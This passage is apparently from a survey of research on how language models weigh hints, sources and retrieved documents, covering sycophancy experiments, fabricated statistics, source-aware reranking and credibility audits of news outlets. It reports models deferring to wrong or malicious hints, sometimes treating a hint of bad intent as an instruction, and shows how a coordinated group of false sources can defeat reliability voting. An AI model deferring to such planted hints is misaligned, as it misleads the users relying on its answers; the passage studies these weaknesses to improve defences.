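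The effect varied widely around that average. On some questions the malicious hint made Qwen less likely to choose the promoted option, and in some of its written reasoning Qwen rejected the option because of the stated intent. In other cases it treated the hint as an instruction to give that answer. The malicious hint also had more effect on the questions where Qwen most readily followed ordinary hints. When the promoted option was wrong, the malicious hint raised its probability by 19 percentage points on the fifth of questions where a friend's hint had the largest effect, compared with 6 points on a comparable random selection.

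For a test closer to retrieval, the researchers put the hint inside a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer page. In one version, they added a sentence before the excerpt warning that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. The warning cut the professor's multiplier from 37 to 8 in Gemma and from 39 to 6 in Qwen. A model that fully followed the warning would have had a multiplier of 1. Nearly all the promoted options in this test were wrong, so it can't show how much the same warning would reduce accuracy when the excerpt is right.

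Guo and colleagues suggest that rewarding agreement during training could produce this behaviour. They taught a tiny model to give some weight to an informative source and none to an uninformative one, then rewarded it for choosing whatever either source named. The model still followed the informative source more, but began following the uninformative one too. This shows that such a reward can cause the problem, but doesn't establish that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. Both of those models are very small, and the researchers leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

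### Wrong answers with a stated reliability

Larger models respond to the number in very different ways. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. Each model first answered without any hint. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a source which is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time had chosen a particular wrong option. They counted only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and measured how often it switched to that option:

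| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded to the source's stated reliability, while Claude did so only when it was 90%. GPT-5.4 rarely switched its answer at any level. Qwen gave up about a quarter of its correct answers regardless of the stated figure, which is the only pattern here that is hard to defend.

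Ravikiran and Vohra describe the results as sensitivity to stated reliability, and call Gemma neither well calibrated nor gullible. The sources are invented and have no track record. The researchers also made every hint wrong on purpose, and the model had no way to detect this. Given the information it had, a hint from a source described as right 90% of the time was real evidence, and switching answers could be the correct response.

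A switching rate of 58.6% could be too high, too low or about right, depending on how sure the model was before it saw the hint, which the experiment didn't measure. Suppose a question has four options and the hint has a likelihood ratio of 27. If the model initially gives the right answer 90% and the hinted option 5%, the hint changes the odds in favor of the hinted option from 5 to 90 into 135 to 90, and the model should switch. If it starts at 97% and 1%, the odds become 27 to 97, and it should stay. The number of options also matters. A source that is right 20% of the time is worse than chance with four options, but with ten its likelihood ratio is 2.25.

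The smallest rates may also be noise. The researchers also tested models with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint, but they didn't report how often models then switched to the same wrong option, so we can't tell whether 1.3% reflects any deference.

Every model switched answers more often when told "A subject expert chose option X", with no number, than when the source was described as 90% reliable, although the margins of error overlap for some models. With the expert hint, Gemma switched 66% of the time, Claude and Qwen 37%, and GPT-5.4 17%. The pooled rate was 41.1% when the hint attributed the wrong option to an expert and 12.5% when it attributed it to most people.

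Following the expert can still be sensible. Pooled across the models, accuracy was 50% with the irrelevant sentence, 85% when the expert named the right option and 30% when the expert named a wrong one. On those figures, hearing from an expert improves accuracy if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time. Real experts' mistakes are probably more tempting than a randomly chosen wrong option, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

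### Speakers who admit to being unreliable

A model can also have a low switching rate because its original answer had a large lead. It changes its answer only if the hint's effect is larger than that lead, so a model with a bigger lead will switch less even if it gives the hint the same weight. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the lead and the hint's effect separately in 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, some straight from pretraining and some after later training. They read the probability of each answer letter directly, without letting the models reason first.

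After later training, the models switched answers less often than their pretrained versions when a user suggested a wrong one. This was because they held their own answers much more firmly, not because the suggestion moved them less. The same firmness could explain GPT-5.4's low rates in the previous experiment. If so, the model wasn't doubting the source, and it would resist good advice just as much.

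Two of the hints came from sources described as unreliable. In one, the user suggested an answer after admitting to getting such questions wrong almost every time. In the other, the answer came from a stranger with the same record. If "almost every time" means 95%, the likelihood ratio on a four-option question is 0.16, so the hint should cut the odds of the named option to about a sixth of their previous value. But no suggestion that endorsed an option moved any of the models away from it. In the pretrained models, the stranger's answer had about the same effect as a sentence that only noted that B was one of the options. Later training led models in every family to discount the stranger's answer, but only slightly.

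Merely mentioning an option in that neutral sentence raised its probability by between half and all of the amount that a professor's endorsement did. Some of the movement towards the 0% predictor may therefore have come from the mention of the letter and not from trust in the predictor. The size of this effect in Guo and colleagues' results is unknown, because they had no such control and their models reasoned before answering. It can't be the whole explanation, because a mention should add about the same amount at every stated accuracy, and this wouldn't explain why raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% made so little difference.

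The results from Yao and colleagues also make it less clear that rewards for agreement are to blame. Pretrained models already moved towards hints from both a professor and an unreliable stranger, and gave the professor more weight. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind in each of five model lineages, using four sets of questions. The released model ranked the two hints in the same order as its pretrained version in 196 of 200 cases. Later training mostly changed the size of the differences. It greatly increased the weight given to a professor or the user in three of the lineages, but changed little in models built on Llama 3.1.

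### Statistics that can't be right

A stated accuracy is only available if somebody has already judged the source. Otherwise the model has to find the reasons for doubt itself, and a fabricated statistic is a good test, because the reason is in the text. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, built workplace chat threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a number, and the model had to settle on one. One source, an analyst, described a sensible method. In some versions the analyst's statistics were plausible, and in others they were impossible or close to it:

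| Number to estimate | Fabricated statistic | Why it is wrong | Models that named the flaw when reviewing the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers retained | A 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts | The interval should be about 73.3% to 76.7% | 95–100% of the time |
| Return on advertising | A p-value of 0.00003 from a test in 14 regions | There are 3,432 ways to split the regions in half, so the p-value can't be below 0.00029 | 0–23% |
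| Prevalence of a disease | A correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data | Measurement error limits it to about 0.75, and the highest published value is about 0.87 | 75–97%, but 20% for GPT-5.4 |

The last column covers six models: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, OLMo 3.1 and GPT-5.4. All six criticised every claim they were asked to review for statistical problems, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

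They measured how far the model's estimate moved towards the analyst with

reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

Reliance is 0 if the model adopts the others' figure and 1 if it adopts the analyst's. In one thread, the others put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%, with an interval only 0.06 points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval looked suspicious and then estimated 52% to 55%, a reliance of 0.8 to 0.9.

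On average, adding fabricated statistics to the analyst's method increased models' reliance on the claim about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. But when the analyst used technical language to describe a method that didn't suit the problem, models gave the claim little more weight than a bare assertion.

The average hides a large difference between the scenarios. Another measure in the paper is the analyst's share of the total influence that the four sources had on the estimate, where equal weighting would be 25%:

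| Model | Retention: no statistics | Retention: valid | Retention: fabricated | Disease: no statistics | Disease: valid | Disease: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
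| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |

In the retention scenario, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst's claim no more weight with the impossible interval than without any statistics. Pradhan and Goley treat that as the rational response, although a stricter reader might also doubt the rest of the analyst's work. In the disease scenario, every model gave the inflated correlation more weight than the realistic one, although five of the six usually spotted the problem when they reviewed the claim alone. This is the strongest evidence for the paper's main conclusion, that models can check claims but don't when they combine sources. The advertising scenario can't support that conclusion, because the models rarely saw the flaw even when they were looking for one.

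Five of the models show their written reasoning, and it is consistent with this explanation. They questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of retention threads and the other two statistics in fewer than 7%. When they questioned the interval, they still endorsed the analyst roughly half to three-quarters of the time. These rates are approximate because another model labelled the reasoning, and its labels for questioning agreed only moderately with a human's.

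Hints about motive had even less effect. In some threads, a source's message mentioned an interest, for instance that a company vouching for the customer figures had also invested in the business. Such disclosures changed reliance on the analyst by an average of 0.018, while giving the analyst a sound method and valid statistics raised it by 0.445. Several of the disclosures were brief or in trade jargon, so a model might have missed their meaning. The result is still a concern for adversarial source auditing, because finding a conflict of interest only helps if the judge uses it.

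### Three prompts that ask for checking

Pradhan and Goley then tried adding instructions to the system prompt, in threads where the analyst disagreed with everyone else. The first was to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically. It did not help, and it slightly increased some models' reliance on the analyst. General warnings had also done little against planted claims.

The second told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that didn't add up. Sonnet, OLMo and GPT-5.4 responded with something close to blanket skepticism, relying less on fabricated statistics (by 0.15 to 0.19) but also less on valid ones (by 0.15 to 0.17). Only Opus was clearly selective, as its reliance on fabricated statistics fell by 0.24 and on valid ones by 0.05. Haiku and Qwen hardly changed.

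The third was a checklist. It asked whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the study, and it told the model to give less weight to any source that failed. Nobody could write such a list without knowing what kind of fabrication to expect, so the researchers meant it as an upper limit on what a prompt might achieve. These are the levels of reliance with and without it:

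| Model | Valid, no checklist | Valid, checklist | Fabricated, no checklist | Fabricated, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The paper describes this result too as blanket skepticism "rather than selective discernment", because the models that clearly cut their reliance on fabricated statistics also cut it on valid ones. That description is too harsh, because the gap between reliance on valid and fabricated statistics widened in all six models, and equal doubt about both would have left it unchanged. In Opus the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22. GPT-5.4 came close to what a developer would want, as its reliance fell by 0.22 on fabricated statistics and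 only 0.04 on valid ones.

Opus and Sonnet still lost a good deal of their reliance on sound evidence. In an office where one report in a hundred contains a fabricated statistic, that loss would probably outweigh the gain. In OLMo and Qwen, the checklist increased reliance on the fabricated statistics as well, perhaps because it drew attention to whichever source had offered numbers. The threads have no true answer, so the experiment can't show how much a model should have relied on a lone analyst with valid statistics, and nobody can compute a Brier score from it.

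### What later training adds

OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of training, so Pradhan and Goley could check whether the later stages help. After finetuning on example answers, the difference in reliance between a suitable method and an unsuitable one was 0.44. It fell to 0.39 after training on human preferences and rose to 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The difference between valid and fabricated statistics rose from 0.02 to 0.06 over the same stages. The last two values are distinguishable from zero, so reinforcement learning may have helped slightly, but at that rate it wouldn't solve the problem. They didn't test the pretrained model, so they can't tell whether the weakness began in pretraining.

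Their explanation is that published statistics are nearly always consistent with the study they come from, so a model learns to associate numbers with good work and gets little chance to learn what bad numbers look like. They suggest that reinforcement learning then adds problems whose figures the model can take as given. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is compatible with their findings from probes of two models, Qwen and OLMo. In both, a probe trained to recognise unsuitable methods in one scenario also worked in the others. A probe for fabricated statistics also worked across scenarios when the claim appeared alone, but was close to chance when the claim was one of four. OLMo still registered the impossible interval in the four-source threads, where a probe trained and tested on that scenario was almost perfect, but there was no general signal that a statistic is invalid.

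They propose training on problems whose premises are sometimes false, so that a model has to check each premise before using it. Sound premises would also have to be common, because all six models already criticised every valid claim when asked for a review. Rewarding them for finding flaws could easily strengthen that habit without making their criticism more accurate.

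## Experiments with retrieval that weighs sources and uncertainty

In the workplace chat threads, the model received every source at once and had to sort them out by itself. A retrieval system can take over part of that work, because it controls whether the model looks anything up and which documents it reads. *Uncertainty-aware retrieval* makes these choices according to how unsure the model is and how reliable each source seems. A complete system would work in this order:

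1. Estimate how unsure the model is of its answer from memory.
2. Search for documents if the uncertainty is above a threshold.
3. Rank the documents by how well they match the question, and perhaps by source.
4. Weigh what the top documents say, according to how reliable each source is and whether the sources agree.
5. Answer, or decline if the evidence is too weak or too evenly split.

Each experiment described here tests only one or two steps of the full sequence, and the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer.

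A search can correct a language model's factual error. In *SeaKR*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked a small Llama 2 model which film director lived longer, Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville. The model first gave Jodorowsky's birth date as 7 July 1929. Their system detected the model's uncertainty, searched Wikipedia and found the correct date, 17 February 1929.

Retrieval can also lead a model to give a wrong answer when it has learned the right one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, asked Llama 3 8B which city had Richard Daley as its mayor for 21 years. The model had learned the correct answer, Chicago, but they then gave it a false passage that named Philadelphia. The model listed Daley's years in office in Chicago and said it had no information about him as mayor of any other city, but still answered "Philadelphia".

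### Searching when the model is unsure

SeaKR measures uncertainty by having the model write the next step of its reasoning 20 times and comparing the model's internal activity at the end of each version. The more the 20 states differ, the higher the uncertainty. If it crosses a threshold, the system searches, takes the top three passages and keeps the one that leaves the model least uncertain. In the Jodorowsky example, the top search result was an interview about a film he couldn't fund. The system used the second result, which gave his date of birth and lowered the uncertainty most.

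The method needs no training. The researchers chose its settings using a sample of questions from the Natural Questions dataset and kept them for five other datasets. The method beat the best earlier method by about 6 points on two sets of multi-step questions and by less than 1 point on a third.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100, on samples of 500 questions:

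| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Searches at every step | 35.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Keeps the top search result | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.0 |

A system that searches at every step, whether or not the model is unsure, scored only 0.3 to 2.1 points lower. Differences this small could be noise, so the experiment is weak evidence that detecting uncertainty makes answers more accurate. The choice of passage seems to matter slightly more. The system discards two of every three passages, and these scores don't show how often a discarded passage had the right answer.

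The system is also least likely to look up the falsehoods that most pages repeat. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% on the knuckle question would write about 14 wrong answers and 6 right ones in 20 attempts, which should be enough disagreement to trigger a search. If 99% of the pages had been wrong, nearly all 20 answers would agree and the system wouldn't search. When the system does search, a passage that repeats the myth may make the model more confident than one that corrects it, and the system would then keep the wrong passage.

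### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

Most search systems of this kind rank documents by *similarity*, a number for how closely a document's content matches the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple change:

score = similarity × source prior

The *source prior* is a fixed rating for the type of source. They set it by judgment at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Suppose that someone asks whether a herb lowers blood pressure and the search finds two documents:

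| Document | Similarity | Source prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated page from a herb seller | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Peer-reviewed trial | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The prior moves the trial to first place, ahead of the seller's page, which ranks first on similarity alone. But if the seller can pass its page off as peer-reviewed, the page scores 0.855 and returns to the top.

The researchers wrote ten questions and built a collection of 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading medical claims. Precision@5, the share of the top five results that are on the right topic, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. This measure counts on-topic documents whether or not they are accurate, so the rise doesn't show that the results became more truthful.

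A better measure of that is how many of the ten false documents reached the top five, and this barely changed. They took 16 of the 50 places without the prior and 14 with it. The number fell on four questions and rose on two. This is a poor result for a test that favoured the method, because the metadata identified every false document as AI-generated or a user's post. One reason may be that the prior also pushes down accurate documents with low ratings. A false post by a user, rated 0.40, can overtake an accurate AI-generated page, rated 0.30. When the researchers gave false documents better labels, the method was less effective at keeping them out.

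The researchers didn't measure how many accurate documents the prior pushed out, but the formula is certain to push out some. An accurate user post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36 and ranks below a government page that hardly addresses the question and has a similarity of 0.45. The researchers call their results exploratory because they used only ten questions. They tested only the ranking, so no model read the documents or answered the questions.

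A passage that closely matches the question can also sway the model that reads it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave five models pairs of real web passages that conflicted on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage each model sided with. Every model except GPT-4 sided much more often with passages that matched the question more closely. Adding a sentence at the top to say that the text was about the question made a passage considerably more convincing, but adding scientific references or a neutral tone made little difference or made it slightly less convincing.

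The models weren't clearly wrong to ignore the references, because another language model had added them and they provided no new evidence. But the sentence at the top provided no new evidence either. A seller who writes a page to match common questions could therefore gain both in the ranking and when the model reads the page. These models are now old, and the researchers told them to use only the supplied text, without showing them web addresses or dates as separate information. The experiment is therefore a limited guide to current models, which may also see where a page comes from.

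### Estimating reliability from agreement

Fixed ratings treat every blog alike. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, instead estimate a rating for each source by checking it against the others:

1. Ask the model a set of factual questions, letting it read one source at a time, and record what each source answers.
2. Let the sources vote on each question, with equal weights at first.
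3. Score each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, leaving out questions on which it has nothing to say.
4. Turn the scores into new weights and vote again, until the weights stop changing.

With N sources and a match rate of w, a source's weight is

v = N × w − 1

If there are as many possible answers as sources, a source that matches the winning answer only as often as chance would predict has a weight of zero. A source that matches it less often has a negative weight, so its vote counts against its own answer. Bayes' rule requires this pattern, but the small models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* didn't follow it.

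For example, one question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources gave November 2018, and a third gave the correct date, November 2017. Majority voting produced 2018. The method produced 2017 because it had estimated the third source's reliability at 0.89 and the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

The researchers simulated sources with different levels of reliability. They estimated the weights on 200 questions from each dataset and tested them on another 1,400, so the experiment covers new claims from known sources. In the hardest version, some of the nine sources were right only 10% of the time and the rest 90%. Majority voting became much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while the weighted vote declined less.

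This can work only if the unreliable sources often contradict each other. Suppose five of nine sources belong to one campaign and always give the same false answer. They win the first vote on every question by five to four. Their match rate is 100% and each gets a weight of 8, while each honest source gets a weight of −1. Voting again with these weights widens the campaign's lead. If the five had each made up a different answer, the four honest sources would have won every vote. As in the experiments on contradictory arithmetic, scattered errors are easier to overcome than coordinated ones. The method also counts reprints as independent votes unless someone groups them first.

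Hwang and colleagues then tried the method on real claims by two politicians and a news account on X, using GPT-4o-mini to check each one against 20 results from Google News:

| Source | Claims that were true | Estimated share true | Correct verdicts | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 64 of 388 (16.5%) | 17.5% | 94.9% | About 8 |
| Politician B | 63 of 104 (60.6%) | 53.9% | 93.2% | About 7 |
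| Account on X | 180 of 244 (73.8%) | 66.0% | 79.5% | About 35 |

The last column is inferred from the others, assuming that the method accepted or rejected every claim. If so, the method rejected 11% to 19% of each source's true claims and accepted roughly a quarter of the false claims from the account on X.

The estimates of each source's overall reliability are very close. But the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news results may have included published verdicts on them. The method did worse on the X account, which posted breaking news that fewer other sources had covered. Hwang and colleagues expect it to struggle on specialised topics for the same reason, and a data void would be even harder.

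A source that is new to the system has no match rate yet. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rates individual documents, without human labels, on the theory that credible documents tend to fit well with other credible documents. The system can apply these ratings outside the model or by changing the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each part of the prompt affects the output. Rating individual documents could help with unfamiliar sources, but coordinated falsehoods are still a problem because the method treats agreement as a sign of truth.

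### Training on documents with credibility labels

Rating documents helps only if the model uses the ratings. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that the models of the time made little use of labels such as "low credibility" in a prompt, much like the models in the experiments on stated reliability. They therefore trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to use such labels.

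The researchers labeled documents in existing question sets as high, medium or low. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer to each question, had it write an explanation that referred to these labels, and finetuned the models to produce such explanations. They report about 15,000 training examples, but the datasets they list add up to about 27,000. The training labels measured only how well a document matched the question.

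The tests used labels with a wider meaning. One set had 321 questions about the news, for which some documents were out of date. Another had 480 multiple-choice questions with a mixture of real stories and fakes written by language models. The researchers labelled old stories and fakes as less credible. As a control, they trained another copy of Llama 2 7B on similar data, but without labels or explanations. All three models in this table saw credibility labels during the test:

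| Llama 2 7B | Outdated news, 80% unhelpful documents | Fake news, half the stories fake | Fake news, two-thirds fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.6% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Trained without labels | 58.9% | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Trained with labels | 82.6% | 47.3% | 46.5% |

The result on outdated news is encouraging because the model had learned what "low" means from poor matches and apparently applied it to old stories. But part of the gain may come from learning to write explanations, since asking ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its score on the same questions from 67% to 81% without any training.

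The control trained without labels did at least as well on fake news. The labels helped Llama by only a few points when three-quarters of the stories were fake. The Mistral version scored 61% in that condition, against 32% for the standard Mistral model, but it had no such control. The paper's claim that the method generalises to misinformation therefore has weaker support than its claim about outdated news.

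In both tests, the researchers decided which documents were credible. The experiment therefore shows whether a model can use someone else's judgment in a new setting, which is useful, but not whether it can judge a source on its own.

Pan and colleagues also tested the alternative of discarding every document with a low label. For ChatGPT, this raised accuracy on outdated news from 67% to 77%. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, it lowered accuracy from 42% to 37% and from 40% to 32%, because the filter removed documents the model needed. Labelling mistakes also lower accuracy when the documents are kept. On one difficult set, the trained Llama 2 7B got 34% right with automatic labels and 63% with perfect ones.

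### Choosing between memory and a document

The systems described so far compared documents with each other. Huang, Chen and colleagues studied what a model should do when a document contradicts the model's memory. They asked each question from six datasets twice, once with a true passage and once with a false one. GPT-4o wrote most of the false passages by altering true ones. For one dataset, the researchers collected real mistakes from Reddit posts.

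The researchers compared several ways of choosing an answer. The simplest was to tell the model to use the passage. Another was to put the passage after the question, warn the model that the passage might be wrong, and tell it to use its own judgment. In a third, the model answered once from memory and once from the passage, then wrote out which answer it trusted more. A fixed rule could also make that choice, keeping the answer from memory whenever the model's confidence in it was high enough.

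Llama 3 8B was bad at comparing its two answers, so they trained it on pairs of its own arguments. When its memory was right and the passage false, they had it argue for its memory, then lied to it and had it argue for the passage. Training taught it to prefer the argument for its memory. When its memory was wrong and the passage true, they did the reverse. These are average accuracies over the six datasets:

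| Model and method | With true passages | With false passages | Share of false passages needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, told to use the passage | 93% | 10% | |
| GPT-4o mini, warned | 92% | 46% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini, compares two answers | 87% | 52% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, told to use the passage | 92% | 10% | |
| Llama 3 8B, warned | 86% | 25% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B, fixed rule | 74% | 43% | 35% |
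| Llama 3 8B, trained to compare | 82% | 42% | 23% |

The last column follows from the other two. Training lowered Llama's accuracy by about 9 points when the passage was true and raised it by about 32 when the passage was false. It therefore improves overall accuracy if more than 23% of the passages Llama reads are false, and reduces it if only 5% are. Huang and colleagues ranked the methods by the average of the two accuracies, which assumes that half of all passages are false. That is far too pessimistic for most searches, although it may be realistic for a topic that a propaganda campaign has flooded.

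By this standard, the plain warning to GPT-4o mini gave the most impressive result. The model lost less than 2 points with true passages and gained 36 with false ones. Pradhan and Goley found that a general instruction to be critical didn't help, but their models had no relevant memory to check the claims against. GPT-4o mini could often recall the answer, and got 59% of the questions right without any passage. That is roughly the highest score it could be expected to get when the passage is false.

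Some of the gain comes from an unfair baseline, since a model told to use a passage isn't necessarily gullible when it does. The Reddit questions may also be easier than they look. GPT-4o screened the posts for claims it thought were false or uncertain, so the set probably leaves out many mistakes that a similar model would believe.

The training improved results on new datasets as well as on those used in training. But the passages came without ratings of their sources, and the model learned to compare claims with its own memory rather than to assess who had made them.

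Training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, can work much worse than training it to do both. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained to resist persuasion towards wrong answers, to accept persuasion towards right ones, or to do both, and tested them on an equal mixture of the two situations. Training only for resistance made the models better at keeping right answers but left them unable to accept corrections. Training only for acceptance had roughly the opposite effect. The models trained to do both had the highest overall accuracy.

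This is some of the clearest evidence that training a model to doubt can make it skeptical of everything if the training never rewards it for changing its mind. The balanced version also helped in discussions between a strong and a weak Llama model, where the pair did well whichever model spoke first. But the persuasion came from other speakers in a conversation, and a model might treat a web page, which can't respond to objections, differently.

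### From visible documents to memorised text

All of these methods act on documents the system can access. None gives less weight to a claim the model learned from a hoax site during training, because neither the system nor the model has a record of where the claim came from.

Much of the improvement in Huang, Chen and colleagues' experiment comes from trusting the training text more, since the model handles a false passage correctly by relying on its memory. Doubt about the training text helps only when the memory is wrong and the passage is right. Llama answered 47% of the questions correctly from memory. If it also got all of those right when a true passage agreed with it, it accepted roughly 84% of the corrections to its wrong answers before training and 67% afterwards. For GPT-4o mini, the warning lowered this estimate from about 84% to 80%. Both models became better at rejecting false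 documents but somewhat worse at accepting corrections to what they misremembered.

Even these cases mix copied falsehoods with guesses. Jodorowsky's wrong birthday was probably a guess, since the model's confidence in it was low. To find out whether a model would abandon a myth repeated on thousands of pages of its training text, an experimenter would have to plant a falsehood in that text, then test whether the system searches and whether the model accepts the correction. Slocum and colleagues tested whether their models accepted a correction, but not whether a system would search for one.

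A more direct approach, which Hwang, Park and colleagues didn't try, would be to extend their method to the model's memory, treating it as one more source and estimating its reliability on each topic. If the model's answers from memory matched the weighted vote on 90% of history questions but only 60% of nutrition questions, that would be a reason to search more often about nutrition, however sure the model seemed. This would be a crude form of calibrated skepticism about the training text. But the model probably learned from many of the same web pages that the search returns, so its memory and the vote would share many errors.

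Any correction is also temporary, because retrieval doesn't change the weights. In a new conversation without the passage about Jodorowsky, the Llama 2 model could give 7 July again.

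## What audits of released models show

A search system that ranks pages by source needs someone to write the ratings, but released models may already have learned ratings from their training text, which contains a great deal about which newspapers people trust. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for such ratings in vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

### The same article under eight mastheads

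They made screenshots of six news articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a railway and a telescope, and changed the newspaper's name at the top. For each screenshot, they asked the model whether it showed a credible, trustworthy news source, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then compared the results with ratings for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. These are the results for their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the paper's average log-odds converted to probabilities:

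| Outlet | Probability of "yes" | Media Bias/Fact Check score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 99.8% | 1.4 |
| Reuters | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | 98.8% | 1.8 |
| BBC | 98.0% | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | 81% | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | 74% | 6.0 |
| The Sun | 34% | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | 1% | 8.0 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. With only eight outlets, the margin of error runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the top four and the bottom four. Among the bottom four alone, the correlation is 0.2, because the model ranks the Mail, the Mirror and the Sun in the opposite order. Liao and Cao single out the Mail as the largest error.

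Page layout explains a little of the gap, because the four reputable outlets appeared in a broadsheet design and the other four in a tabloid one. Without mastheads, the two designs differed by about 1 in log-odds, compared with 5.8 between the two groups of outlets.

The website's ratings are contested, as Liao and Cao acknowledge, and they centre on the English-speaking world. The model's training data may also have included those ratings or articles about them. A ranking can't show calibration, which depends on how often each outlet's claims turn out false.

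### Outlet against evidence

The researchers also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language.

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlets | 99% | 83% |
| Less reputable outlets | 27% | 1.5% |

By one audit's measure, the outlet mattered 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. The auditors conclude that the model gives more weight to the outlet than to the evidence it is shown.

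That conclusion is too harsh. The question was whether this is a credible news source, so the answer should depend heavily on the outlet. Good sourcing also multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 25 in both groups, which is how Bayes' rule combines separate pieces of evidence. The experiment can't show whether 25 is the right number, or whether the outlet should have counted as much as it did, because none of the articles had a known error rate.

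The model could clearly distinguish well-sourced articles from poorly sourced ones. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended on the article and hardly at all on the outlet. Telling the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap between outlets by 89%. It also cut the probability for a poorly sourced article in a reputable paper from 83% to about 0.1%, which looks like an overcorrection, since a newspaper's record is part of the evidence.

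Five of the seven models tested gave the outlet more weight than the sourcing. In four, a web address alone outweighed the sourcing. A famous reporter's byline or an expert quoted in the text had much less effect. The gap between the most and least trusted outlets generally grew with model size.

### Changing the model's internal activity

To find out where the judgement forms, Liao and Cao had the model read an article under the National Enquirer's name. They then replaced its internal activity, one layer at a time, with its activity for the same article under the Daily Mail's name. Replacing the activity at any of the first 18 of its 28 layers changed almost nothing. At layer 21, the swap moved the answer 85% of the way to the model's answer under the Daily Mail's name. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the activity affects the answer.

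They also found a pattern of activity associated with low credibility and added it while the model read articles from reputable outlets. The gap between outlets fell by 41%, and the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. The same pattern worked on other outlets, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, at 61% of the strength.

The model therefore seems to have a general representation of an outlet's reputation that developers could turn up or down. But the adjustment affects all outlets together, so it couldn't correct how the model treats the Daily Mail without changing how it treats the others. The additional outlets were also famous, so the test doesn't show how the model would treat an unfamiliar site.

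The ranking hardly changed when the researchers translated the articles into Chinese and Spanish, or when they used screenshots of seven real news sites. It changed more when they reworded the question, and the paper's measure of agreement fell from 1.00 to about 0.5 on two of the five wordings. All seven models have 14 billion parameters or fewer.

A model that can identify an outlet's poor reputation when reading a page may still have learned as much from that outlet in training as from others. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a document's apparent source made little difference to how much models learned from it.

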